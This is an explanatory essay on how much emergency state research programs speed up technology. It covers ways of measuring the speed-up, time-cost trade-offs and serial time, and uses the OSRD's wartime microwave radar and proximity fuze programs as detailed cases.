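# How much emergency state programs speed up technology, and what that implies for frontier AI

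## What a crash program is and how its speed-up is measured

A crash program is a state-backed effort that puts speed ahead of cost to obtain a particular technology in an emergency. The best known is the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb during the Second World War. Others produced microwave radar, mass-produced penicillin, long-range missiles and, in 2020, vaccines against COVID-19. A crash program may be part of a mobilization, in which a government uses money, legal priority and direction to turn much of an industry toward one goal.

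If a government treated artificial intelligence as an emergency of this kind, how much sooner would more capable frontier AI arrive? Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Past emergencies can help answer this question only if "sooner" has a definite meaning, which it lacks in most retellings of wartime science.

### The baseline and the clock

The baseline is the time the same technology would have taken without the crash program. The compression factor is the baseline divided by the time actually taken. A factor of 2 means the program halved the time.

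The factor depends heavily on where the clock starts and stops. Suppose a laboratory discovers a new kind of battery in year 0. The government decides to fund it in year 8 and signs the first contract in year 9. A prototype works in year 11, the army first uses the battery in year 12, and factories can meet the whole demand by year 14. Suppose also that without the program the prototype would have come in year 17, first use in year 19 and mass supply in year 24. The compression factors are then:

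| Clock starts at | Stops at prototype | Stops at first use | Stops at mass supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery (year 0) | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Decision to fund (year 8) | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| First contract (year 9) | 4.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 |

The same history and baseline can give a speed-up factor anywhere from 1.5 to 4, depending on where the clock starts and stops. An enthusiast can get a high figure by starting at the contract and stopping at the prototype, while a sceptic can get a lower one by starting at the discovery. The number of years saved varies less because it depends only on the end point. It is six years at the prototype and ten at mass supply. For a forecast about AI, the natural start is the decision to fund, because whatever researchers have discovered by then is available with or without a program.

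The larger difficulty is that nobody observes the baseline. Historians have to substitute something else, such as earlier expert forecasts, a rival country's progress, or the field's previous pace. All of these can mislead. The experts may have been too pessimistic, which would exaggerate the speed-up. A rival may have been short of money or under bombardment. A field that had been slow for a decade may have been about to speed up anyway. In *Organizing Crisis Innovation*, Gross and Sampat (2020) concede that without a counterfactual nobody can say for certain which features of the American wartime effort were essential. They add that much of the evidence comes from the people who ran it, who may lack perspective or objectivity.

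### Ways to buy time

A development project is a set of steps, some of which cannot begin until others end. The longest chain of dependent steps is the critical path, and it sets the earliest possible finish. Speeding up a step outside this path does not make the project finish sooner. The step or input that limits the project's speed is the bottleneck, and it changes as the work proceeds. Once chemists have a drug, for example, the project may be short of fermentation tanks.

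Putting more people and money on each step speeds up the work, but only up to a point. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Only the people already doing the work can train the newcomers, which takes time away from that work. The number of pairs of people who may need to talk also grows much faster than the headcount, from 45 in a team of ten to 1,225 in a team of fifty. Some tasks cannot be divided at all. Brooks called his law an outrageous oversimplification, and it applies to people who join late. If a program hires heavily at the outset, the new people have time to make up for the time spent training them.

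When nobody knows which solution will work, a program can follow parallel paths, pursuing several solutions at once. This saves time because the program doesn't have to wait for one attempt to fail before starting the next, though it doesn't make any single attempt faster.

A program can also overlap its stages by starting a later one, such as building the factory, before the earlier one is finished. In 1946 the historian James Phinney Baxter called this the "telescoping of stages". It causes rework, because the later stage has to begin on guesses about the earlier one. At-risk production takes the same idea further. The government pays to make a product, or to tool up for it, before anyone knows whether it works, and loses the money if it doesn't.

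The remaining methods depend on state powers. Legal priority gives a project first claim on steel, machine tools or scarce specialists. It speeds up the favored project partly by slowing others, so it cannot speed up everything at once. A government can also waive procedures such as competitive bidding, or antitrust rules that would keep rival firms from sharing results. Some procedures exist for good reasons. Gross and Sampat note that in wartime American medicine, the need for speed sometimes led to experiments on prisoners that were questionable even by the looser standards of the day.

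### What haste costs

During the Cold War, economists began to study what it costs to develop technology faster, largely because the US Air Force was buying so many weapons in a hurry. In 1962, Merton Peck and F. M. Scherer proposed that any development project has a curve relating time to cost. They held that a manager could finish sooner by adding talent, overlapping tests or running parallel approaches, but that each further month saved would cost more than the last (recounted in Scherer 2011, *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*).

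Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, had been working on the case for duplicate effort. His worked example of 1961, which Scherer reproduces, concerns a new fighter aircraft. Building and flying a prototype takes 20 months and $10 million. It shows whether the design is a good one, needing 20 more months and $50 million, or a poor one, needing 50 more months and $100 million. Each design has a 40 percent chance of being good. If the Air Force builds several prototypes at once, it carries on with a good one if it has one, and with a poor one if not. Averaged over the possible outcomes, the plans compare as follows:

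| Plan | Expected months | Expected cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 58 | 90 |
| Two at once | 50.8 | 88 |
| Three at once | 46.5 | 90.8 |
| Five at once | 42.3 | 103.9 |
| Up to three, one after another | 65.7 | 80.4 |

Ordering two prototypes is both faster and cheaper than ordering one, because the second makes it less likely that the Air Force will end up with a poor and expensive design. Beyond two, more speed costs more money. In the last row, which Scherer added, the buyer drops a poor design and tries another, which costs the least and takes the longest. Testing takes 20 months and finishing a good design takes another 20, so the total time cannot fall below 40 months however many prototypes the Air Force orders. Even with unlimited money, the compression factor relative to the single-prototype plan is therefore at most 1.45.

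Trying several approaches in parallel saves more time when each is less likely to succeed and when failed attempts offer nothing to build on. Scherer's *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (1966) gives an example with ten approaches, each with a one-in-five chance of solving the problem, for a combined chance of 89 percent. Running all ten at once takes one period and costs ten trials. Running them one at a time until one succeeds takes about four and a half periods on average and costs about four and a half trials, so the parallel approach is more than four times as fast for a little over twice the money. The premium for speed grows with the chance of success the buyer wants. In Scherer's calculations, running every trial in a single period cost about three times as much as spreading them over 25 periods for a 95 percent chance of success, and 4.3 times as much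 for a 99 percent chance. Running trials in sequence has a further advantage when the results of one can improve the next.

The larger the benefits of success, the more it is worth spending on speed, and the more approaches are worth running in parallel. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, gave compatible advice to the Air Force: run parallel projects when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. An emergency strengthens the case for speed. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, argue that in a crisis spending too much on research usually does less harm than spending too little, so a government that cannot work out the right amount should err on the high side.

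Some measurements support the theory, though they come from projects that were not emergencies. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971), in *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*, studied the curves for 29 product innovations, relying partly on managers' own estimates. David Teece, in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* (1977), examined 20 projects to set up factories abroad with American technology and again found that shorter schedules cost more. Costs were more sensitive to schedule cuts in large projects and where nobody had yet sold the technology commercially, as is usual in a crash program. These projects can show what it costs to trim a schedule, but they offer little guidance on cutting one by half or more. As Scherer observed, researchers can seldom repeat a development project under controlled conditions to see what a different pace would have cost.

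General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile program, rejected the idea of a trade-off between speed and cost. He told Scherer in the early 1960s that the quickest way was also the cheapest. He was partly right, because a project that drags on pays for managers, guards and rent for longer. For that reason, Peck and Scherer's own curve shows costs rising again for the slowest programs. A sluggish program can therefore save money by speeding up. Once it has removed the slack, it can go faster only by duplicating work and taking risks.

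### The part that cannot be hurried

The 40-month floor in Nelson's example is a case of serial time: steps that must follow one another and that more money or people cannot shorten. A vaccine trial has to wait for people to meet the disease, and concrete has to cure. Call the share of the baseline that consists of such steps s, and let the program do everything else k times as fast. Then:

compression factor = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

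If a technology would ordinarily need ten years, with s = 0.3 and k = 5, the three years of serial work stay the same and the other seven shrink to 1.4. The program takes 4.4 years, a compression factor of about 2.3, even though it does most of the work five times as fast. As k grows, the total approaches three years but can't fall below that, however large the budget. Computer scientists call the same formula Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up a computer program little when part of it must run in sequence.

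In the ten-year example, doubling k from 5 to 10 cuts the total from 4.4 years to 3.7. Lowering the serial share from 0.3 to 0.2, with k still at 5, cuts it to 3.6. So a program that has already spent heavily may gain more from avoiding one year of waiting than from doubling the pace of everything else. Overlapping stages and waiving procedures matter because they can reduce the serial share, while extra staff can only raise k.

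The formula simplifies by treating the project as a single chain and lumping together steps that may speed up by very different amounts. The value of s is also not fixed by physics alone, since some delays are merely customary, and planners often discover which ones only when somebody tries to do without them. Still, the formula replaces the vague question of how much effort a state could make with two narrower questions about how much of the work responds to effort and how strongly.

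### The OSRD and the choices it faced

Several of the wartime cases passed through one American agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). In June 1940, as France was falling, the engineer and science administrator Vannevar Bush persuaded President Franklin Roosevelt to create its predecessor, the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC). The committee had eight members and no other staff. A year later Roosevelt placed it inside the new OSRD, under Bush, and added medical research and a mandate to develop inventions beyond the laboratory stage. All this happened before the United States entered the war in December 1941, so measuring from Pearl Harbor makes the programs look faster than they were.

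OSRD's yearly spending rose from $6.2 million in fiscal year 1941 to $142.5 million two years later, and it spent $536 million in all through more than 2,500 contracts, according to Gross and Sampat (2021) in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat (2022) estimate the total at over $9 billion in 2022 dollars and the agency's peak personnel at about 1,500. People who want a crash program usually invoke the Manhattan Project, which grew out of OSRD's work. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects of the World War*, regard OSRD as the better model for some problems, because it worked on dozens of problems at once and collaborated closely with the people who would use the results.

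The NDRC decided at the start to hire universities and companies rather than build its own laboratories, and it had to invent a contract for the purpose. The contractor agreed to investigate a stated problem and report by a set date, but was free to choose the method. The committee could review a proposal within a week, and Bush could approve it the next day. Work could then begin under a letter of intent, often weeks or months before anyone signed the contract. Contracts typically ran for six months, on the understanding that good progress would bring an extension.

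The NDRC put speed ahead of thrift and fairness. It at first paid overhead at 50 percent of labor costs for universities and 100 percent for companies, and a postwar review of the largest contractors found that about half had been overpaid, as Gross and Sampat report. The agency favored institutions that already had the staff and equipment. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology alone received 23 percent of the research money, and ten universities together received more than 60 percent. By October 1941, 78 percent of the country's leading physicists had joined the work. After that, more money could not recruit many more of them, and OSRD ranked its projects to decide which should get scarce scientists and materials first.

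Gross and Sampat use this history to identify the choices that any crisis research agency has to make. The agency must first work out whether the obstacle is missing knowledge or the difficulty of producing and distributing something already known. It then has to choose between one approach and several, depending on how uncertain the solution is. Whether to gather the researchers in one place depends on how well the problem can be divided. Most radar research went to a single laboratory because the parts of a radar set have to work together, while chemists in many places could test malaria drugs separately.

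Companies will not lend their best people without some assurance about who will own the results. Several companies refused the NDRC's first contract, which left all patent decisions to the government. So the committee let most industrial contractors keep their patents in return for a free license for military use. It kept stronger rights over work for which the government had supplied much of the equipment and staff, and over atomic research once a bomb looked possible.

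A program can coordinate its projects loosely or closely. Coordination helps when one project can avoid repeating another's mistakes, or when a single large customer, such as an army, can explain what it needs. Otherwise, meetings and reports take time from people who are already short of it.

The agency also has to decide when to build factories. Gross and Sampat favor building them before the technology is proven when the need is large and immediate and production would otherwise be slow to expand. The atomic and penicillin programs did this. Radar sets were more often developed and tested before they were manufactured, because their designers kept improving them.

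## Microwave radar, 1935–1945

Radar finds distant objects by bouncing radio waves off them. A transmitter sends out a burst lasting perhaps a millionth of a second, then stays silent for a few thousandths of a second while a receiver picks up the echo. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so the delay gives the distance. An echo from an object 1,000 yards away returns after about six millionths of a second. The antenna sends the bursts out in a beam and gets the strongest echo when it points straight at the target, which gives the direction.

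A narrow radar beam can separate two aircraft that a wide one would merge. *Radar*, the official American account of 1945 by the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy, explains that the width of a given antenna's beam is proportional to the wavelength, so the beam is fifteen times narrower at 10 centimeters than at 1.5 meters. This mattered most in aircraft, which cannot carry a large antenna. *The Cavity Magnetron* (Blanchard, Galati and van Genderen, 2013) points out that a wide beam from an aircraft also strikes the ground, whose echo hides any target farther away than the aircraft's height. A night fighter using a wide beam at 3,000 meters could therefore not detect a bomber 4,000 meters ahead.

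Engineers understood the advantages of microwaves well before the war, but could not generate them with enough power for radar. Ordinary transmitting tubes produced enough power at a wavelength of 1.5 meters, but at much shorter wavelengths no known generator produced more than about a hundredth of what a radar set needed.

### Four countries before the war

By the early 1930s, researchers in Britain, Germany, the United States and Japan were working on radio detection. *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), a study for the U.S. Office of the Secretary of Defense, compares their progress.

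Britain feared bombers and moved fastest toward a working defense. A committee under the chemist Henry Tizard first met in January 1935, and in February the radio scientist Robert Watson-Watt and his colleague Arnold Wilkins showed that they could detect an aircraft by radio. In December the Treasury released £60,000 for five stations to guard the Thames estuary. These were the first of Chain Home, a coastal line that worked at a wavelength of about 13 meters.

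Learning to use the stations took as long as building them. In August 1936 the Royal Air Force (RAF) began experiments at Biggin Hill, an airfield near London, on turning radar reports into orders for fighter pilots. The RAF expected this to take a few months, but it took two years. By September 1939, 18 stations had land lines to Fighter Command, and a sighting could reach the fighter bases in as little as four minutes. Britain had by then placed radar contracts worth £10 million. It had gone from first demonstration to working air defense in about four and a half years.

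Germany had better equipment. Its navy ordered the first operational shipboard radar in 1936, and its Freya early-warning set was more advanced than Chain Home. But the Germans sent radar reports through their ground observers' existing network, which was too slow, and each air district defended itself without a central control room.

American work went more slowly because nobody felt an urgent need for it. In December 1934, Robert Page of the Naval Research Laboratory picked up pulse echoes from an aircraft over the Potomac. According to *New Eye for the Navy* (Allison, 1981), the aircraft had to fly so close that an observer could have seen or heard it more easily. The Navy received its first production radar set in May 1940. In Japan, the army and navy each experimented with radar during the 1930s but put little effort into it until war broke out in Europe.

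### The magnetron and the Tizard mission

Soon after the war began, the British Admiralty paid physicists at Birmingham and Oxford to develop tubes for a wavelength of 10 centimeters. The main Birmingham team worked on the klystron. John Randall and Henry Boot, who had little to do at the time, worked on a cavity magnetron instead. Redhead (2001) writes in *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron and Its Introduction into Canada* that they worked out its basic design in one afternoon in November 1939.

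The cavity magnetron is a copper block with a central chamber and several round cavities opening into it. A magnetic field makes electrons from a heated cathode circle past the openings, and the cavities resonate, much as a bottle hums when someone blows across its neck. The dimensions of the cavities set the wavelength. On 21 February 1940 the first model produced 400 watts at 9.8 centimeters, about a hundred times the power previously available. By August the General Electric Company's laboratory near London, helped by a French improvement to the cathode, had a sealed tube that produced 10-kilowatt pulses.

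Others had worked on cavity magnetrons before Randall and Boot. An engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories filed a patent on a four-cavity magnetron in 1934, and two Soviet researchers reached about 300 watts by 1937. In April 1939 a Japanese team got 500 watts at 10 centimeters from an eight-cavity tube. None of these led to a large microwave radar program. Randall and Boot's design was easier to cool and manufacture, and Britain badly needed it.

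Britain also needed American factories. In August 1940 Winston Churchill approved a mission led by Tizard to trade military secrets for help with technology and production. On 19 September its members showed the magnetron to Alfred Loomis, a financier and physicist who headed the NDRC's microwave group. The group, formed in July, had no good source of microwave power. After talking to Loomis, Secretary of War Henry Stimson wrote in his diary that the Americans were getting "the chance to start now two years ahead of where we were".

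### From the rooftop to the front

The NDRC put most microwave work into one new laboratory, as the British visitors had urged. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began research on 10 November 1940, several months before the contract was final. By early December, Bell Laboratories had delivered five copies of the magnetron. Gross and Sampat report that in January 1941 the staff were tracking aircraft around Boston from MIT's roofs.

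Prototypes followed quickly. On 10 March a set flew in a bomber and proved very good at finding ships. Another was operating on the destroyer *Semmes* by 14 May, and later that month a prototype for antiaircraft guns tracked an aircraft automatically. On 30 June the Navy signed the first production contract for a set based on the laboratory's work. Even so, the forces received no American microwave equipment for operational use during 1941. The sets they had when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor all came from the older, long-wave programs.

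The laboratory spent its first two years mainly on the core technology and by 1943 was shifting toward engineering, production and field support. The bottleneck had moved from generating power to making reliable sets in quantity and training people to use them. In September 1941 the Navy estimated that it would need 2,000 maintenance technicians and more than 10,000 radar operators by the summer of 1942, and its schools could not train them fast enough.

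Combat use therefore came well after the first prototypes:

- The US Navy began fitting radar to its submarines in large numbers in 1942. Captains used the SJ, a microwave set, to follow merchant ships at night and in storms.
- British bombers were using H2S, a 10-centimeter set that showed the ground through cloud, by the beginning of February 1943, almost three years after the magnetron's first test.
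- The SCR-584, which aimed antiaircraft guns, grew out of the prototype of May 1941. It fought at Anzio in Italy in early 1944, when German jamming had made older sets useless, according to Invention & Technology's *The Road To Radar*.
- The Radiation Laboratory started designing Microwave Early Warning, a very powerful long-range set, in the spring of 1942. To save time it began building seven itself in late 1943 while industry prepared for full production. The first to see action watched over the Normandy landings in June 1944.

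By the end of the war, MIT's Radiation Laboratory had almost 4,000 staff and had recruited about one in ten American physicists. It spent close to $4 million a month at its peak, according to its successor, the MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and industry built $1.5 billion of radar to its designs. Estimates of the number of radar systems it developed range from just over 100 to 150. The Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy valued all the radar delivered to the American forces by July 1945 at about $2.7 billion, while Gross and Sampat put wartime radar procurement at over $3 billion.

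The laboratory's contracts totaled $106.8 million, according to the Wikipedia article *MIT Radiation Laboratory*. If that is right, the research cost about a fourteenth as much as the equipment it led to.

### Why Germany and Japan fell behind

German researchers were the first to explore centimeter waves systematically. In January 1939 Germany, short of technical staff and without a strong enough generator, officially dropped the work to concentrate on longer waves. It learned of its mistake on 2 February 1943, when a British bomber carrying H2S radar came down near Rotterdam. German engineers had a copy ready for testing within six months and had closed most of the gap by late 1944, but by then Germany no longer had enough aircraft to carry the new sets.

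The key invention and an emergency order were evidently not enough for Japan to keep up with Britain and the United States in radar. Japan had a powerful magnetron ten months before Britain but made little use of it. Its navy ordered a crash program of radar development in August 1941 but did not test radar on a ship until mid-1942. At the end of the war, Japanese radar was roughly as advanced as British radar had been in 1940 or American radar in 1942.

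The Office of the Secretary of Defense attributes the Allied lead to central direction, support from senior leaders, cooperation between allies, and close ties between scientists and the people who used their equipment. It blames Axis failures on rivalry between services, excessive secrecy and complacency. The comparison covers only four countries, which differed in many ways at once, so it cannot test these explanations separately, though some fit the history better than others.

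The case that help between allies sped up radar is strong, because the events came close together. The Americans had been looking for a source of microwave power, the British brought one, and a new laboratory was working within two months. Germany, by contrast, gave Japan little help. When it finally handed over the plans for one of its best radar sets, Japan built three and put one into experimental operation.

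Ties between scientists and users also mattered a great deal. At Biggin Hill, officers and researchers worked out together how to use radar information. American forces in Hawaii had radar but no comparable system for using it. On the morning of the Pearl Harbor attack, an Army set detected the Japanese aircraft close to its maximum range of 150 miles. Only two people were on duty at the information center, and the senior one mistook the echoes for American bombers.

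Central direction had mixed results. The Tizard committee and the Radiation Laboratory both focused scattered work. But the Royal Navy insisted on its own radar laboratory, against Tizard's wishes, and had working sets at sea by 1938. The US Navy's Bureau of Engineering secretly hired the radio company RCA to build a rival to the Naval Research Laboratory's set, tested both in January 1939 and chose the better one. The British magnetron came from a small side project that nobody had stopped, whereas Germany abandoned centimeter waves by official decision. Central direction helped when it brought people and money together, and did harm when it closed off an approach that later proved right.

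Rivalry between the armed services wasted effort. The German navy hid its early-warning radar from the air force until 1938, and Japan's army and navy developed incompatible devices for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones. But Japan had, by one estimate, only 5 to 10 percent of the research staff that the United States considered necessary for a full radar program, a shortage too large for better cooperation to make up.

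Secrecy slowed both sides. Japanese civilian scientists could not board the warships that carried their radar sets, so they had trouble learning how the equipment behaved at sea. Britain planned to have its bombers drop strips of foil, called Window, to confuse German radar, but held them back for more than a year for fear that Germany would copy the idea. German leaders can fairly be called complacent after 1939, when they thought their lead was safe. Complacency explains less of Germany's original decision, because the country was short of engineers and had some reason to drop a line of research that looked blocked.

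### How much time the program saved

The United States gained from both the British magnetron and the program that exploited it. Stimson's figure of two years is the best available estimate of the gain from the magnetron alone. It rests on the judgment of Loomis, who knew the state of American work as well as anyone. But he was speaking in the first excitement of seeing the device and could not know how soon an American team would have found something similar. Bell Laboratories already had its 1934 patent to build on. A reasonable range for the gain is one to two years.

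To judge the program, one can compare American sets for similar uses from before and after the autumn of 1940:

| Set | Work begins | Production or first use | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy air-warning set, long-wave | January 1934 | May 1940 | 6.3 years |
| SJ submarine set, microwave | November 1940 | 1942 | 1.2 to 2.1 years |
| Army SCR-268 antiaircraft set, long-wave | Early 1936 | December 1940 | About 4.8 years |
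| Army SCR-584 antiaircraft set, microwave | November 1940 | Early 1944 | About 3.2 years |

The naval sets suggest a compression factor between 3 and 5, and the antiaircraft sets one of about 1.5. The naval figure is surely too high, because the later designers inherited pulse transmitters, receivers, displays and a way to share one antenna between sending and receiving, all of which the earlier teams had to invent. The antiaircraft figure may be too low, since the SCR-584 was a much more ambitious machine than the SCR-268, and its development time is measured up to a battle, while the SCR-268's is measured up to the start of production. A factor of about 2, or one to three years saved on a typical set, is a plausible but rough middle estimate.

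Blanchard and colleagues put the Allied lead over German radar at two or three years. That figure combines the effects of the magnetron and the program, and it also depends on Germany having abandoned centimeter waves and then caught up partly by copying a captured set. It is at least consistent with the other estimates. Together, the magnetron and the program probably brought American microwave radar forward by two to five years. The lower half of that range is the safer estimate, because without the British magnetron a wartime program would have searched hard for a substitute.

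## The proximity fuze, 1940–1945

A fuze sets off the explosive in a shell. An antiaircraft shell seldom hits an aircraft directly, so it has to burst close enough for its fragments to damage it. At the start of the war gunners used time fuzes, which they set before firing according to where they expected the aircraft to be. A small error in the setting made the shell burst too far away to do harm. Radar gave ships a better measure of the target's range, but they still had to fire large numbers of shells because of errors in the fuze settings (Howeth, *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*, 1963).

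A proximity fuze does not have to be set before firing. It contains a small radio that transmits a signal, detects the reflection from a nearby aircraft and sets off the shell when the reflection is strong enough. Inventors in several countries had suggested such fuzes long before 1940, and some held patents, but none had shown how to make a radio that could survive being fired from a gun, or how to mass-produce it. The US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance had considered a heat-sensing fuze for a decade without making progress.

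### From drop tests to combat

In August 1940 the NDRC gave the problem to a new group, named Section T after its chairman, Merle Tuve, a physicist at the Carnegie Institution of Washington. The group investigated photoelectric, acoustic and radio fuzes in parallel. Porter recalls in *Recollections on the Development of Radio-Controlled Proximity Fuzes* that most people thought a fuze for shells was unrealistic and wanted to settle for rockets, which accelerate far more gently. Tuve and his colleague Richard Roberts tested whether a shell fuze was feasible by dropping and spinning the tiny vacuum tubes sold for hearing aids, and found that some were surprisingly strong.

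By the spring of 1941 radio looked the most promising, and Section T gave up the alternatives. Work on photoelectric fuzes for other weapons continued elsewhere until October 1943, when the radio type had clearly met every requirement, according to the wartime reports in the Naval Historical Center's *Radio Proximity (VT) Fuzes*. The main steps were:

| Date | Event | Months from start |
|---|---|---|
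| Mid-August 1940 | Work begins | 0 |
| September 1941 | A complete fuze works in a test firing | 13 |
| January 1942 | 52 percent of a test batch works, and the Navy orders pilot production | 17 |
| August 1942 | Fuzes destroy target drones in trials from the cruiser USS *Cleveland* | 24 |
| September 1942 | Full production begins | 25 |
| 5 January 1943 | The cruiser USS *Helena* shoots down a Japanese aircraft | 29 |
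| 14 August 1945 | Total output reaches 22 million | 60 |

Section T had a working fuze after 13 months and needed 16 more to get it into combat. The Navy shortened this second stage by ordering pilot production when almost half the fuzes still failed, because even these would be much better than time fuzes. Combat results showed that the Navy was right. In 1943, by Howeth's figures, American ships fired about 9,100 proximity-fuzed and 27,200 time-fuzed 5-inch shells at aircraft, and the proximity fuzes accounted for 51 percent of the hits, which made them about three times as effective per round.

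In March 1942 the program outgrew its quarters, and OSRD hired Johns Hopkins University to run it. The university rented a garage in Silver Spring, Maryland, for what became the Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), whose staff grew from 100 in 1942 to 700 in 1944. According to Johns Hopkins APL's *APL and the VT Fuze*, output grew from 500 fuzes a day in the first month to over 40,000 a day at the end of 1944 and some 70,000 in the last months of the war. More than half of the 22 million fuzes were made in 1945. The cost per fuze fell from $732 in 1942 to $18 in 1945, and all the fuzes together cost about $1 billion.

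### Britain's earlier start

Britain had begun almost a year before the United States. In October 1939 William Butement, a radar designer, proposed a radio fuze much like the one that later succeeded, and by June 1940 his colleagues were firing prototypes in rockets. According to Pye Telecom History, the electronics company Pye began work on a fuze for shells in September 1939 at the request of the physicist John Cockcroft, and made its own miniature tubes for it. The tubes apparently did not work reliably until August 1941, and the project never went beyond prototypes. British experts had meanwhile concluded that nobody could make a fuze rugged enough to be fired from a gun, at least during the war.

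The Tizard mission brought the British results to Washington in September 1940, and Cockcroft, one of its members, discussed them with Tuve at Tuve's home. Berl, in *In Defense of Freedom*, credits that conversation with persuading Tuve that the electronics were feasible and that he should concentrate on shells. Tuve later insisted that the circuit his group got working was not the British one. A patent suit eventually credited Butement with inventing the concept and Section T with promptly putting it into practice. Burns (1996) also calls the radio fuze a British invention.

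Britain was short of factories as well as confidence. In 1940 it was buying thousands of tubes from American manufacturers for its own fuze experiments. According to the press report *Anti-Aircraft Fuse*, the Ministry of Supply claimed the invention in September 1945 but acknowledged that American industry, with its greater capacity, had made every radio proximity fuze used in action. Britain also had less reason to persist once the United States had taken on the job. The British effort is therefore poor evidence of how long a country working alone would have needed.

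Germany, which had no such ally, began work on proximity fuzes in the early 1930s and was still developing them when the war in Europe ended. In *The Development of the Radio Proximity Fuze*, Allard blames competition between German research groups and military leaders who did not make clear what they wanted. At Section T, by contrast, the technical leaders also had authority to spend money, and one organization oversaw everything from research to quality control. Allard was writing in APL's own journal, so he had little reason to look for less flattering explanations. But the German experience shows that many years of work could fail to produce a usable fuze.

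### What set the pace

The concept required no new physics. From the outset Section T expected rugged vacuum tubes to be the hardest part, and in 1944 Tuve described in a letter what had happened to five companies that started on them between 1940 and 1942. All five produced designs that survived firing and worked in fuzes. Their production records were very different:

| Company | Result |
|---|---|
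| First | Never got beyond laboratory production, despite heavy spending on pilot lines over two years |
| Second | Produced tubes continuously from early 1941, but never more than 4,000 a day |
| Third | Had fairly successful tubes in 1940, but never made more than 20,000 a day |
| Fourth | Was making 260,000 a day by September 1944 |
| Fifth | Made two million tubes of poor quality before production stopped in early 1943 |

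The fourth company was almost certainly Sylvania, which joined the program in the autumn of 1941. Howeth describes it as the only firm that combined quality with quantity. According to Porter, Sylvania's Roger Wise had required from the beginning that factories be able to produce the tube in enormous numbers. Tuve blamed the third company's low maximum output on a design unsuited to fast production. He was explaining the outcome after the fact, and the companies also differed in equipment and management, so the letter cannot prove that design accounted for the whole difference.

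It does show how badly an early choice could have gone. If Section T had backed only the second company, which was in steady production months before Sylvania joined, the *Helena* might still have had its fuzes in January 1943, since the first month's output was only 500 a day. But each fuze needed several tubes, so 4,000 tubes a day would have supplied 1,000 fuzes at most. The parallel contracts probably did little to hasten first use, but they increased the supply from enough for a few ships to enough for whole armies.

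Testing was the other major constraint. Nobody could calculate whether a tube would survive being fired, so the engineers shot it from a gun pointed straight up, dug it out of a field and looked for damage. James Van Allen, a physicist who worked on the tubes, describes this routine in *The Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University*. He would telephone the results to an engineer at the manufacturer Raytheon in Massachusetts, or take the train there and return with an improved batch.

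Section T had to run its rounds of trial and error in sequence, so it worked to shorten each one. Eventually it could, within two days, examine a batch of fired fuzes, order a change by telephone, have the Crosley Corporation build new fuzes in Ohio, and fire them. Crosley had at first insisted that any change would take two weeks and seven approvals. Roberts went to the assembly line and found that the workers only needed a different basket of components, so most of the two weeks had been due to custom.

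Berl notes that manufacturers were setting up assembly lines in 1941, while Section T was still testing handmade fuzes. The Navy then wrote loose specifications so that Crosley could add improvements without stopping production. Tuve told his staff not to save money. Carnegie Science quotes him as saying of anyone working in the laboratory, "I only want him to save time."

The Navy kept pressing for speed through its liaison officer, Commander William Parsons. Porter remembers Parsons reporting that delay was causing the loss of a battleship every three months, a cruiser every month and 150 lives a day. At least the battleship figure was far too high, because the US Navy lost no battleships after Pearl Harbor. The staff nevertheless believed something like Parsons's report and worked through many nights.

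The rush to get the fuze into battle left it with one serious flaw. Section T designed it around a battery that was already available, and in tropical heat the battery went dead after a few months. Van Allen had to return to the Pacific to set up stations where crews could replace the batteries. The Navy did not receive fuzes with a longer-lasting battery until about May 1944.

The program also diverted much industrial capacity from other work. NIST's *Radio Proximity Fuzes* repeats an estimate that radio fuzes of all kinds used about 25 percent of American electronics manufacturing capacity and 75 percent of plastics molding capacity. NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, ran the sister program for bombs and rockets, whose fuzes had to withstand much less force than shell fuzes. It demonstrated its concept in February 1941, but its fuzes came into wide use only toward the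 end of the war. Lower priority may partly explain the delay, as may the ban on using proximity fuzes over land.

### One burst in a million

Section T tolerated many failures, but not those that could kill the gun crew. Van Allen warned officers to expect at least 15 percent of the shells to fail or burst too early in flight, which wasted ammunition but did not endanger the firing ship. The limit for bursts at the gun's muzzle was one in a million rounds.

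No test program could confirm such a rate directly, because the engineers would have had to fire about three million shells without an accident to be 95 percent confident of it. They relied instead on several independent safety features and on inspecting samples of the safety switches from each day's production. They had to check safety again when they adapted the fuze to other guns, and the American and British forces eventually required 30 models.

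The standard probably caused some delay. Fuzes without the final safety mechanism performed well against a suspended aircraft in April 1942, but a satisfactory mechanism wasn't ready until the middle of the year, and the *Cleveland* trials followed in August. Waiting for the mechanism added at most four months, and perhaps much less, because other work continued in the meantime.

Section T accepted the delay because an accident could have set the program back further. Gunners had to trust a secret device they had never seen, and Porter recalls that the section regarded premature explosions as one of the greatest threats to the fuze's adoption. The designers therefore added safety features. According to Porter, nobody ever traced such an accident to the fuze.

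### Holding the fuze back

An unexploded shell on land might give the enemy a fuze to copy or help them jam its signal. The Combined Chiefs of Staff, who directed the American and British war effort, therefore banned the fuze wherever the enemy might recover one. Ships could use it against aircraft at sea but not to bombard a coast. Even at sea, the Allies waited about six months longer to introduce it in the Atlantic and Mediterranean than in the Pacific, partly because they expected the Germans to be better than the Japanese at detecting and jamming radio signals.

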